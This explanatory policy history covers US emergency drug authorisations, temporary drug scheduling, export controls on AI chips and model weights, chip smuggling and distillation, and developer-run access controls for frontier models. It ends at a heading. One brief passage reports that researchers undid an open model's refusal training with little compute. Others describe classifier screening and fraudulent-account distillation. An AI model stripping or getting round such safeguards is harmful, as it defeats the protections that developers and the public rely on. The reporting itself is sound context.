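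The FDA attaches conditions to the authorisation. As far as the emergency allows, doctors and patients must be told that the product has only emergency authorisation, what is known and unknown about it, and what the alternatives are. Patients must also be told that they may refuse it and what consequences, if any, refusing would have. Manufacturers must keep records, and harmful effects must be reported. The FDA may restrict who distributes or administers the product.

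An authorisation lasts until the FDA revokes it or the Health Secretary ends the declaration, with enough notice for people to dispose of stocks. Patients who have already started an unapproved product may then continue if their doctor thinks it necessary. The FDA must review authorisations periodically, and after a year the Health Secretary must write to the manufacturer explaining the obstacles to ordinary approval.

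Congress committed all decisions on emergency authorisation to "agency discretion", a phrase that normally keeps courts from reviewing them. Even a manufacturer that meets every test has no right to an authorisation, and patients have little chance of overturning one. When a doctors' association sued for wider access to hydroxychloroquine in 2020, the case ended without a ruling on whether the FDA had decided correctly. The FDA must at least publish its reasons, which the Commerce Department does not do when it refuses an export licence.

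### Three decisions in 2020

The FDA had authorised only a few dozen products for emergency use before Covid-19, according to Morrison Foerster's *Because No One is Immune to the Law*. About a year into the pandemic, it had issued more than 600 authorisations. It treated hydroxychloroquine, antibody tests and vaccines very differently, although all three came under the same emergency.

**Hydroxychloroquine** is an old malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and arthritis. Laboratory experiments suggested that it might act against the new coronavirus, and in March 2020 a French team reported good results from a non-randomised study of 36 patients. President Trump promoted the drug. On 28 March the FDA authorised doctors to give donated stocks to hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial.

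In Britain, the RECOVERY trial had begun assigning hospital patients to treatments at random. On 5 June it reported that 25.7% of the 1,542 patients given hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial ruled out any large benefit. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days. Doctors could still prescribe ordinary supplies off-label, as they had been able to before March.

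**Antibody tests** show whether someone has probably had an infection. The FDA's policy on them was partly a reaction to its earlier strictness about tests for the virus itself. Before the emergency, hospital laboratories could usually develop their own tests without permission, but after the Health Secretary's declaration of February 2020, the FDA expected them to obtain an emergency authorisation first. The CDC's own test was faulty, so the country had very little testing for most of that month.

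On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without an authorisation if they had checked the tests themselves, notified the agency and stated on the label that it had not reviewed them. More than 100 tests were on sale by the end of April. Many were inaccurate, and some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval. On 4 May the agency gave companies ten working days to apply for authorisation. It also required tests to detect at least 90% of past infections and give a negative result for at least 95% of people who had not been infected.

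Even a test that met those standards could give misleading results. If 500 of 10,000 people had had the virus, the test would correctly identify 450 of them but would also wrongly identify 475 of the other 9,500. More than half of the positive results would be wrong. In 2021 two senior FDA officials wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the March policy had been flawed.

Vaccines had to meet a much higher standard. In June 2020 the FDA announced that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases, and that the lower end of the confidence interval for that estimate should be above 30%. In October it added that a company seeking emergency authorisation should have followed at least half of its trial participants for two months after their last dose. Section 564 does not require any of this, but the FDA could ask for it because its power to authorise is discretionary.

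Pfizer and BioNTech tested their vaccine in a trial of about 44,000 people. Of the 170 who developed Covid-19 at least a week after the second dose, eight had received the vaccine and 162 the placebo. As the two groups were almost equal in size, the vaccine had prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). An advisory committee debated the data in public on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day and Moderna's a week after that.

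### Why the same emergency gave different answers

The threshold formula from the first section, p > H / (B + H), helps to explain the contrast. Suppose a patient has a dangerous disease with no treatment, and a new drug would bring a benefit of 60 if it works and do harm of 15 if it doesn't. The doctor should use the drug if the chance that it works exceeds 15/75, or 20%. If an approved drug already provides most of the benefit, the new one might add only 5, and the threshold rises to 15/20, or 75%. This is why the lack of an adequate alternative matters so much in section 564.

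A vaccine goes to healthy people, most of whom would not have become seriously ill that year. With a benefit of 15 and a harm of 60, which are also invented numbers, the threshold is 80%. A bad vaccine could also injure many people before anyone noticed, and make the public distrust other vaccines. An emergency lowers the threshold for both products, but the threshold for the vaccine remains much higher.

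On these numbers, authorising hydroxychloroquine in March was defensible. A one-in-five chance of benefit was optimistic but not absurd, and patients were dying. But the calculation leaves out what doctors would learn by waiting. Patients who can get a drug outside a trial have less reason to join one, and a large trial settled the question after only 11 weeks. The FDA partly allowed for this by limiting the authorisation to patients who could not join a trial.

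The formula is less helpful for antibody tests, because a wrong result harms people only if they act on it, for instance by visiting an elderly relative. The tests had modest benefits because no treatment depended on the result, and the risk of misleading people was real. It therefore made sense to require companies to prove the tests were accurate before selling them.

### Where politics came in

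The FDA faced the most political pressure over medicines with the least evidence behind them. Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that requested the hydroxychloroquine authorisation, later alleged that his superiors had pushed for much wider access and removed him from his post after he resisted. The Health Department disputed his account.

On 23 August, the day before the Republican convention, the FDA authorised blood plasma from recovered patients. At the announcement with Trump, Commissioner Stephen Hahn claimed the plasma would save 35 of every 100 patients. He had confused a relative reduction in deaths between two groups of treated patients with the share of all patients saved, and he corrected himself the next day.

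The two-month rule for vaccines meant that no company could realistically apply before the presidential election on 3 November. The White House held up the guidance, so on 6 October the FDA put the rule in briefing papers for its advisory committee. The White House then cleared the guidance, which Trump called a "political hit job". In December the *Washington Post* reported that his chief of staff had told Hahn to authorise Pfizer's vaccine by the end of the day or resign. Hahn called this an untrue representation of the conversation. The committee had already voted, so the pressure could have changed the timing by only a few hours.

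The published standard gave the FDA some protection, because anyone who wanted a vaccine authorised sooner had to overrule the standard in public. The agency had published nothing comparable for hydroxychloroquine. The protection also depended on officials who were willing to resist, companies that publicly promised not to apply early, and a vaccine that easily met the standard.

Waiting to authorise a vaccine also put lives at risk, as more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 by early December 2020. It is hard to say how many lives an authorisation a few weeks earlier would have saved, because supplies were short and only about three million people had received a first dose by the end of the year.

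The FDA has since tried to settle more of these questions in advance. In guidance for test manufacturers, it sets out the evidence it will want in a future outbreak and requires fewer laboratory studies than before, according to RAPS's *FDA slashes number of analytical tests for IVDs*.

### Temporary permission in other countries

Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the United States. It used a rule that lets the authorities temporarily permit the supply of an unlicensed medicine during an outbreak. The European Union instead granted a conditional marketing authorisation on 21 December, which licenses a medicine on less complete data than a standard approval requires. The authorisation lasts a year, and the company must complete its trials and apply for renewal.

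Japan created an emergency approval in May 2022 for medicines that are presumed to be effective and whose safety the company has confirmed. The government used it that November to approve ensitrelvir, a Covid-19 pill, for a limited period, and granted the drug ordinary approval in 2024. Permission under the European and Japanese systems expires unless the company acts, whereas an American authorisation continues until the government ends it.

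### How the Covid-19 authorisations are ending

The general public health emergency for Covid-19 ended on 11 May 2023, but the emergency authorisations rested on a separate finding. In March, the Health Secretary had amended that finding to include a "significant potential" for an emergency, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2023). This allowed the authorisations to continue even if the emergency was over.

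On 27 August 2025 the FDA revoked its authorisations for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. Section 564 allows revocation if the original criteria no longer hold, or if "other circumstances" make it appropriate to protect public health or safety. The FDA used the second, broader ground. Its *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025) cites widespread immunity and the availability of approved vaccines for older people and for younger people with a high-risk condition. It also states that the decision was not based on safety concerns.

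The approved vaccines did not cover healthy young children, who lost their authorised access, and no Pfizer vaccine remained available for under-fives, as Contemporary Pediatrics' *FDA pulls clearance of Pfizer, BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for children under 5* reported. Doctors could still give healthy children an approved vaccine off-label. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. linked the decision to politics, describing the authorisations as "once used to justify broad mandates", according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions on their use*. The FDA could withdraw access with little risk of losing in court because it had the same discretion it had used to grant access quickly in 2020.

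Kennedy ended the remaining Covid-19 declarations on 29 June 2026, saying that emergency powers should be "temporary and targeted" (RAPS's *This Week at FDA*). Authorisations for tests, masks and other devices end on 26 December 2026 (Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization*, 2026). Those for drugs last until 29 June 2027, more than seven years after the declaration that allowed them. FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* still lists the antiviral Paxlovid for adolescents, although the agency approved it for adults in 2023.

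A separate law lets the Health Secretary issue a declaration protecting those who make and administer emergency medical products from most lawsuits over injuries. HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended this protection for Covid-19 products to the end of 2029.

### Emergency restrictions

Under an emergency restriction, access stays open until the government acts. Examples include the June 2026 order on two Claude models and a power to shut down AI systems that was proposed in Congress later that year. American drug law has a much older version. If the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) finds that a substance poses an "imminent hazard to the public safety", it can place the substance in Schedule I, the most restrictive class, after 30 days' notice and without the usual scientific evaluation and hearing.

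On 5 December 2026 HHS (2026) announced two such orders. They cover three related opioids and 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH). The leaves of the kratom tree contain small amounts of 7-OH, which shops had been selling in concentrated form.

The table compares this power with pathogen registration and the emergency use authorisation.

| | Access to select agents | Emergency use authorisation | Temporary drug scheduling |
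|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | The pathogen, the laboratory and the person | A product and its use in a declared emergency | The substance |
| Who decides? | CDC or the Department of Agriculture, after an FBI check | FDA, after a cabinet secretary's declaration | DEA |
| If the authority is silent? | No access | No emergency use | Sales continue |
| Who proves what? | The laboratory: that it is safe and secure. The person must not be in a barred group | Usually the manufacturer: that the product "may be effective" and its benefits outweigh its risks | DEA: that there is an imminent hazard |
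| How long does it last? | Up to three years, renewable | Until revoked or the declaration ends | Two years, plus one more if permanent scheduling is under way |
| Public criteria and reasons? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal? | Within the department, then federal court | None in the statute | No direct court review, only a defence in a criminal case |
| Withdrawal? | At once if health or safety requires it | When the criteria fail or public health justifies it | DEA can lift it, or it lapses |

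Patients can refuse a bad drug that was authorised by mistake, but users and sellers cannot opt out of a mistaken ban on a good one. The two-year limit on scheduling orders partly makes up for this, and it matters more because the law bars direct challenges to an order in court. Someone prosecuted under an order can still dispute its validity as a defence, as the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

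### What stops a temporary measure becoming permanent?

A time limit forces officials to decide whether to renew a control, but they can do so without reconsidering the evidence. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Some of them may be harmless or medically useful, and researchers complained that the ban made it harder to find out. Few politicians wanted to be responsible for letting a fentanyl ban expire, so Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025.

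Emergency authorisations have no time limit. Walsh and Blandon note in *When Will the Emergency End?* that declarations for Ebola and Zika remained in force long after those outbreaks had left the news, some for more than seven years. They don't consider this bad, because the declarations keep useful products available. Diseases can return, and a manufacturer may not find it worthwhile to seek ordinary approval for a test that hospitals rarely need.

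The manufacturer's own interests can end an emergency authorisation, because ordinary approval lets it keep selling after the emergency. Pfizer obtained ordinary approval for adults within nine months of its vaccine's authorisation. The incentive is weaker when the market is small or the product's trials might fail, and a firm in that position is better off if the emergency has no fixed end. The European requirement to renew each year addresses this more directly, because a company that has not done its promised trials has to explain why.

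Recent declarations have also stretched what counts as an emergency. On 31 August 2026 Kennedy allowed emergency authorisations of pain drugs for wounded troops. HHS's *Declaration that Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization* (2026) lists "firearms, projectiles, and explosive devices" among the dangers. Congress had widened the military part of the law in 2017 to cover threats like these, and better pain relief for soldiers may well be worthwhile. But soldiers will always face gunfire, so this emergency has no natural end. The authorisations will last until the drugs receive ordinary approval or an official withdraws them.

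## 2018 to 2026: export licences for AI chips and model weights

The Export Control Reform Act of August 2018 ended 17 years of reliance on emergency powers. It left the licensing system's lists, licences and exceptions largely unchanged. Its main new requirement was that the government look for technologies that no list yet covered.

Section 1758 of the Act requires officials from several departments to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. Congress defined neither word. The officials must take public comments and consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would slow the technology's spread. The Commerce Department must then require a licence to export the technologies, at least to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The Act lets the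 department impose interim controls without first writing a regulation, for example by informing a single person that an export needs a licence.

The search went slowly. In November 2018 the department asked for comments on 14 fields, some as broad as biotechnology and AI. By 2022 it had controlled a few dozen narrow items and had stopped trying to distinguish emerging technologies from foundational ones. That year's chip controls relied mostly on the Act's general powers and began with letters to a handful of companies.

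### How an "is informed" letter works

1. Officials conclude that a kind of sale carries an unacceptable risk of ending in a use that the rules already restrict, such as military use in China.
2. A senior official of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notifies the company. The official may do this by telephone but must confirm it in writing within two working days.
3. From then on the company needs a licence for the items and destinations in the letter, even if the published control list does not require one.
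4. The company applies in the ordinary way or stops selling.
5. The requirement lasts until BIS withdraws the letter or replaces it with a published rule.

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. The requirement took effect at once and also covered any future chip about as powerful as the A100. It became public five days later, when Nvidia had to warn investors that about $400 million of sales that quarter were at risk. Nvidia's rival AMD received a similar letter. Within days, the government allowed Nvidia to continue the part of its work on the H100 that it was doing in China.

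The published rules followed six weeks later. A letter is faster than a rule because the government doesn't have to draft, clear and publish a regulation. It also gives buyers no warning to stockpile. A letter binds only the companies that receive it, so it works best when only one or two companies make the item.

It is also easy to reverse, which makes it useful in bargaining. In May 2025 the department sent letters barring American companies from selling chip design software to China, and it lifted the restriction about five weeks later as part of a trade truce.

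Outsiders usually can't see what a Commerce Department letter requires or why. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a Republican senator was still demanding the department's letters to Nvidia, to find out what officials had told the company about a customer they suspected of diverting chips.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The rules of October 2022 scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

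Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It also sold a similarly slowed version of the H100, called the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which were legal when Nvidia sold them.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of data exchange and added one of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This was meant to stop buyers from combining many small but efficient chips. A chip now needed a licence if it met any of these tests:

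- a score of at least 4,800;
- a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6;
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then treated the published thresholds as design rules and built the H20 to fall just below them, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The H20 also reads from memory faster than the H100, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, but neither test measured memory speed.

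Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The 2022 rules therefore used the "foreign direct product" principle, under which a chip made abroad falls under American law if its maker used certain American software, technology or equipment, as practically every advanced chip factory does. The 2023 rules extended the licence requirement to more than 40 further countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* applied the principle to more chipmaking machines.

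TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, was deceived into making large numbers of processor parts that ended up with Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Since January 2025, chip factories have had to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless its designer is on an approved list or the factory can show otherwise.

AI chips meet several of the conditions that encryption software did not. One company designs most of them, another makes nearly all of them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Nobody can copy a chip by downloading it. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a developer of frontier models needs tens of thousands of them, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. But a server with eight chips fits in a van, and its price of around $300,000 makes smuggling worthwhile. Its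 owner can also keep it in Malaysia and sell the computing power to a customer in Shanghai.

### A licensing system for the whole world

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but how freely a country could buy them depended on its group. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, faced almost no limits. Exporters could expect to be refused licences for China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. The remaining countries, including India, Switzerland, Poland and Saudi Arabia, had quotas.

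Each of these countries had a quota of chips with a combined score of 790 million up to the end of 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the quota equalled about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could obtain about 1,700 chips a year outside the quota with little formality. Data centre companies that met security standards could exceed the quota by a wide margin. However, an American company in the scheme had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one quota country.

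The rule also contained the first export control on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. It applied only to models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose weights the developer kept private. Developers in the United States and the allied countries could use an exception for most destinations. 50,000 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed would take about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Without a control on weights, a country under embargo could have avoided that training by obtaining a copy of the weights.

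Weights copy as easily as the encryption programs of the 1990s, but few people hold them and running a large model takes expensive hardware.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Nvidia objected to the rule, as did governments whose countries were placed in the quota group when their neighbours were not. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

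Formal repeal took another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates it to 19 November 2026 and notes that companies had been unsure until then which parts still applied. The repeal also removed the entry for model weights. The government had restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter in June 2026.

### Licences for a share of the sales

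In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all. By July officials had changed their minds, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips in China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids fees for a licence application. The administration did not write the arrangement into a regulation. It raised little money because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

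In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200's total processing performance, the measure used in the export rules, is nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must show, among other things, that the sales will not cause a shortage for American customers, that the volume sold to China will not exceed half the volume sold in the United States, and that the buyer screens its own users.

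An American laboratory must also test the chips, so chips made in Taiwan enter the United States on their way to China. The government can then collect its 25% as an import tariff, which the Constitution allows.

Does a licence sold for revenue still serve security? In the threshold formula from the first section, a fee F arrives whether or not the buyer turns out to be safe. Permission is then the better choice when

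pB − (1 − p)H + F > 0, or p > (H − F) / (B + H).

If selling to a safe buyer brings a benefit of 10 (B) and selling to an unsafe one does harm of 90 (H), officials need to be 90% sure the buyer is safe before they approve a sale without a fee. A fee worth 5 lowers that threshold to 85% but gives officials no new information about the buyer. The H20 needed no licence if it was harmless, and a fee of 15% of its price did not reduce any danger it posed.

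In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a security argument for the sales that does not depend on the fee. He argued that selling China second-rate American chips would keep its programmers dependent on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) that he also wants the world's AI to run on American hardware.

The H200 rule still applies security tests to the buyer, the volume and the use, so it remains a security measure with a charge attached. The 15% arrangement is much harder to call a security measure, since officials published no test that a sale had to pass. Both gave the Treasury a financial interest in approvals. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, contrasts this transactional approach with strict enforcement and predicts that Washington will settle somewhere between them.

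H200 sales to China can still be approved case by case, but the more powerful Blackwell chips that succeeded the H200 remain off the Chinese market. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s but still earned $2.4 billion from weaker chips in China in its latest quarter.

| | "Is informed" letter | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | H200 licence for China |
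|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Sales described in a letter to one company | The chip or model, the country, the buyer's headquarters and the quantity | The chip's performance, then the buyer and volume |
| Who decides? | A senior BIS official | BIS, with other departments | BIS and other departments, on terms the President announced |
| If the authority is silent? | Sales continue until a letter arrives, then stop | No export beyond the exempt quantities | No export |
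| Who proves what? | Officials need only state an unacceptable risk | Large buyers: that they meet security standards | The exporter: supply, buyer checks and testing |
| How long does it last? | Until withdrawn or replaced | Quotas ran to the end of 2027 | As the licence states |
| Public criteria and reasons? | No | Public criteria | Public criteria, but unpublished decisions |
| Appeal? | Within the department | Within the department | Within the department |
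| Withdrawal? | At any time | At any time | At any time |

### Rented computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent restricted chips in another country legally, because the law controlled the movement of chips and treated computing as a service. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, according to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026).

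The rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November also addressed this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s, and an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between linked sites. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American-owned.

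Morrison Foerster warn that BIS also made "contestable" claims about whether some earlier rentals had been lawful.

In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the law gives that power to the Commerce Department. Within weeks, Congress was investigating the department's handling of Nvidia.

### How many chips get through

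All figures for chip smuggling are inferred, because nobody counts smuggled chips directly. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a later estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined.

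Researchers can check for smuggling independently by comparing what one country reports exporting with what the other reports importing. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At around $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, the gap of about $3 billion would be some 80,000 chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. Chips smuggled past both countries' customs would not appear in either country's figures.

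*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, estimates the total power demand of the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to between 750,000 and a million chips. The firm sells its data to investors and does not publish most of it. Still, the estimates rely on different enough methods that their agreement on a large number is some evidence for it.

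The routes are better documented. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, company registers and trade data to trace chips bought by universities, shipments through South-East Asia and the ownership of a large importer.

Prosecutions have covered only a fraction of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case over $160 million of Nvidia chips, in which a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. A year later it unsealed charges against Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*). The indictment alleges that he conspired to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf (AP, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

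Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed it was happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

### Copying a model through its answers

A Chinese developer can also benefit from American chips without direct access to them, by distilling a model that was trained on them. In distillation, a company puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. No chips or model weights cross a border, and the main obstacle is the seller's terms of use. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

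In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

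### Do the controls hold?

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the gap could reach nine months.

Critics see this as evidence that the controls have failed and mostly affect who profits from the trade. Four years of restrictions have cost American companies sales and given Huawei a protected home market, yet China is still less than a year behind. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

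Supporters of the controls can cite the same estimate, because if almost half of China's computing power comes from chips that the United States could in principle cut off, enforcement could still achieve a great deal. Buyers' willingness to pay smugglers' prices also suggests that China cannot easily make comparable chips itself. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated Huawei's total computing power output at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and doubted that it would catch up by 2030, because export controls limit its most important ways to expand.

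The two readings partly concern different controls. Controls on chipmaking machines seem to have worked much better than those on chips, as one would expect, since the machines are few, enormous and dependent on their makers for repairs. The size of the gap in models is weaker evidence for either reading, because it also depends on talent, distillation and how much American developers publish. A nine-month lag is also a larger gap in capability when models are improving quickly. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been free to buy Blackwell chips from the start.

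### The defence bill of December 2026

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members often attach other measures to it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a chip bill removed from the defence bill. In July 2026 members moved to add three new chip bills, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

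The measures gained support in November after Huang admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denies. All three measures are in the final text released on 8 December. The House could vote on it the same week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

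The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, with no official able to license exceptions. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If it did nothing, the sale could go ahead, the same default as in the 1938 drug law. To block a licence, Congress would normally have to pass a law that the President could veto, so the power may draw attention to sales more often than it stops them. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would give part of November's rule a firmer legal basis.

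The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips after export, by location or by inventory. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can add delay but cannot make a distant chip reply faster than the signal can travel. A chip that stops replying may have gone to China or may be switched off, so someone still has to check in person. Nvidia has already announced that it will require some customers abroad to run its tracking software.

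The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines, where the controls have worked best. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions. Faisal reported that negotiators had softened one provision, so that the Dutch company ASML would need an American licence to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so.

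## 2019 to spring 2026: proposals to license AI and access rules set by developers

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided almost entirely by themselves who could use their models. From 2023, some of them joined senators and researchers in asking the government to require licences, but Congress had passed no licensing law by spring 2026.

### From staged release to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could extend a few lines of text into several plausible paragraphs. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published only a small version and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

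This "staged release" delayed access for nearly everyone instead of checking each user, and the delay could last only until someone else built an equivalent model. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 without publishing its weights. Customers applied for access and sent text over the internet to computers that OpenAI controlled, which ran the model and returned an answer. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, described this approach in *Structured Access* (2022). He distinguished controls on use, which limit who may use a model and for what purposes, from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from altering the model or building a copy without the restrictions.

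A company that runs a model on its own computers can check a customer's identity before opening an account. It can use a separate program, called a classifier, to screen each request and answer and block any that are dangerous. It can also keep records of what customers do, close accounts that break the rules and train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. If someone finds a way round the safeguards, the company can fix the weakness for every customer at once.

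A developer loses all these controls when it publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. In February 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta published the weights of the next version openly, and researchers used less than $200 of computing to undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

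### Why defenders came first

By early 2026 the best models could find and exploit flaws in software, and their safeguards were obstructing people who repair such flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code. The code's owner and an attacker could make this request in the same words, so a filter could not distinguish them by the wording. In February OpenAI therefore began to verify the identity of security professionals and relax its safeguards for them. It also offered a smaller, invitation-only programme for those who needed more permissive models.

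Anthropic restricted access to its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, more tightly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan a general release. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use.

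In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in the power, water and healthcare sectors. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose partners for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements before getting access.

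OpenAI decided whom to give access mainly by identity. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises "clear, objective criteria" and says it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI also restricted its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a limited group of vetted organisations and researchers, which made its approach more like Anthropic's.

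Both companies gave defenders access first because attackers and defenders can search for the same flaws, and whoever finds them first has the advantage. Once a defender repairs a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against updated machines. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so the head start would be short.

The value of a head start depends on how fast people can fix flaws. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. For example, a software project that received 30 valid reports a month and could fix only 20 would still have 60 open flaws after a six-month head start, when attackers obtained a similar model.

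### How Daybreak sorts its users

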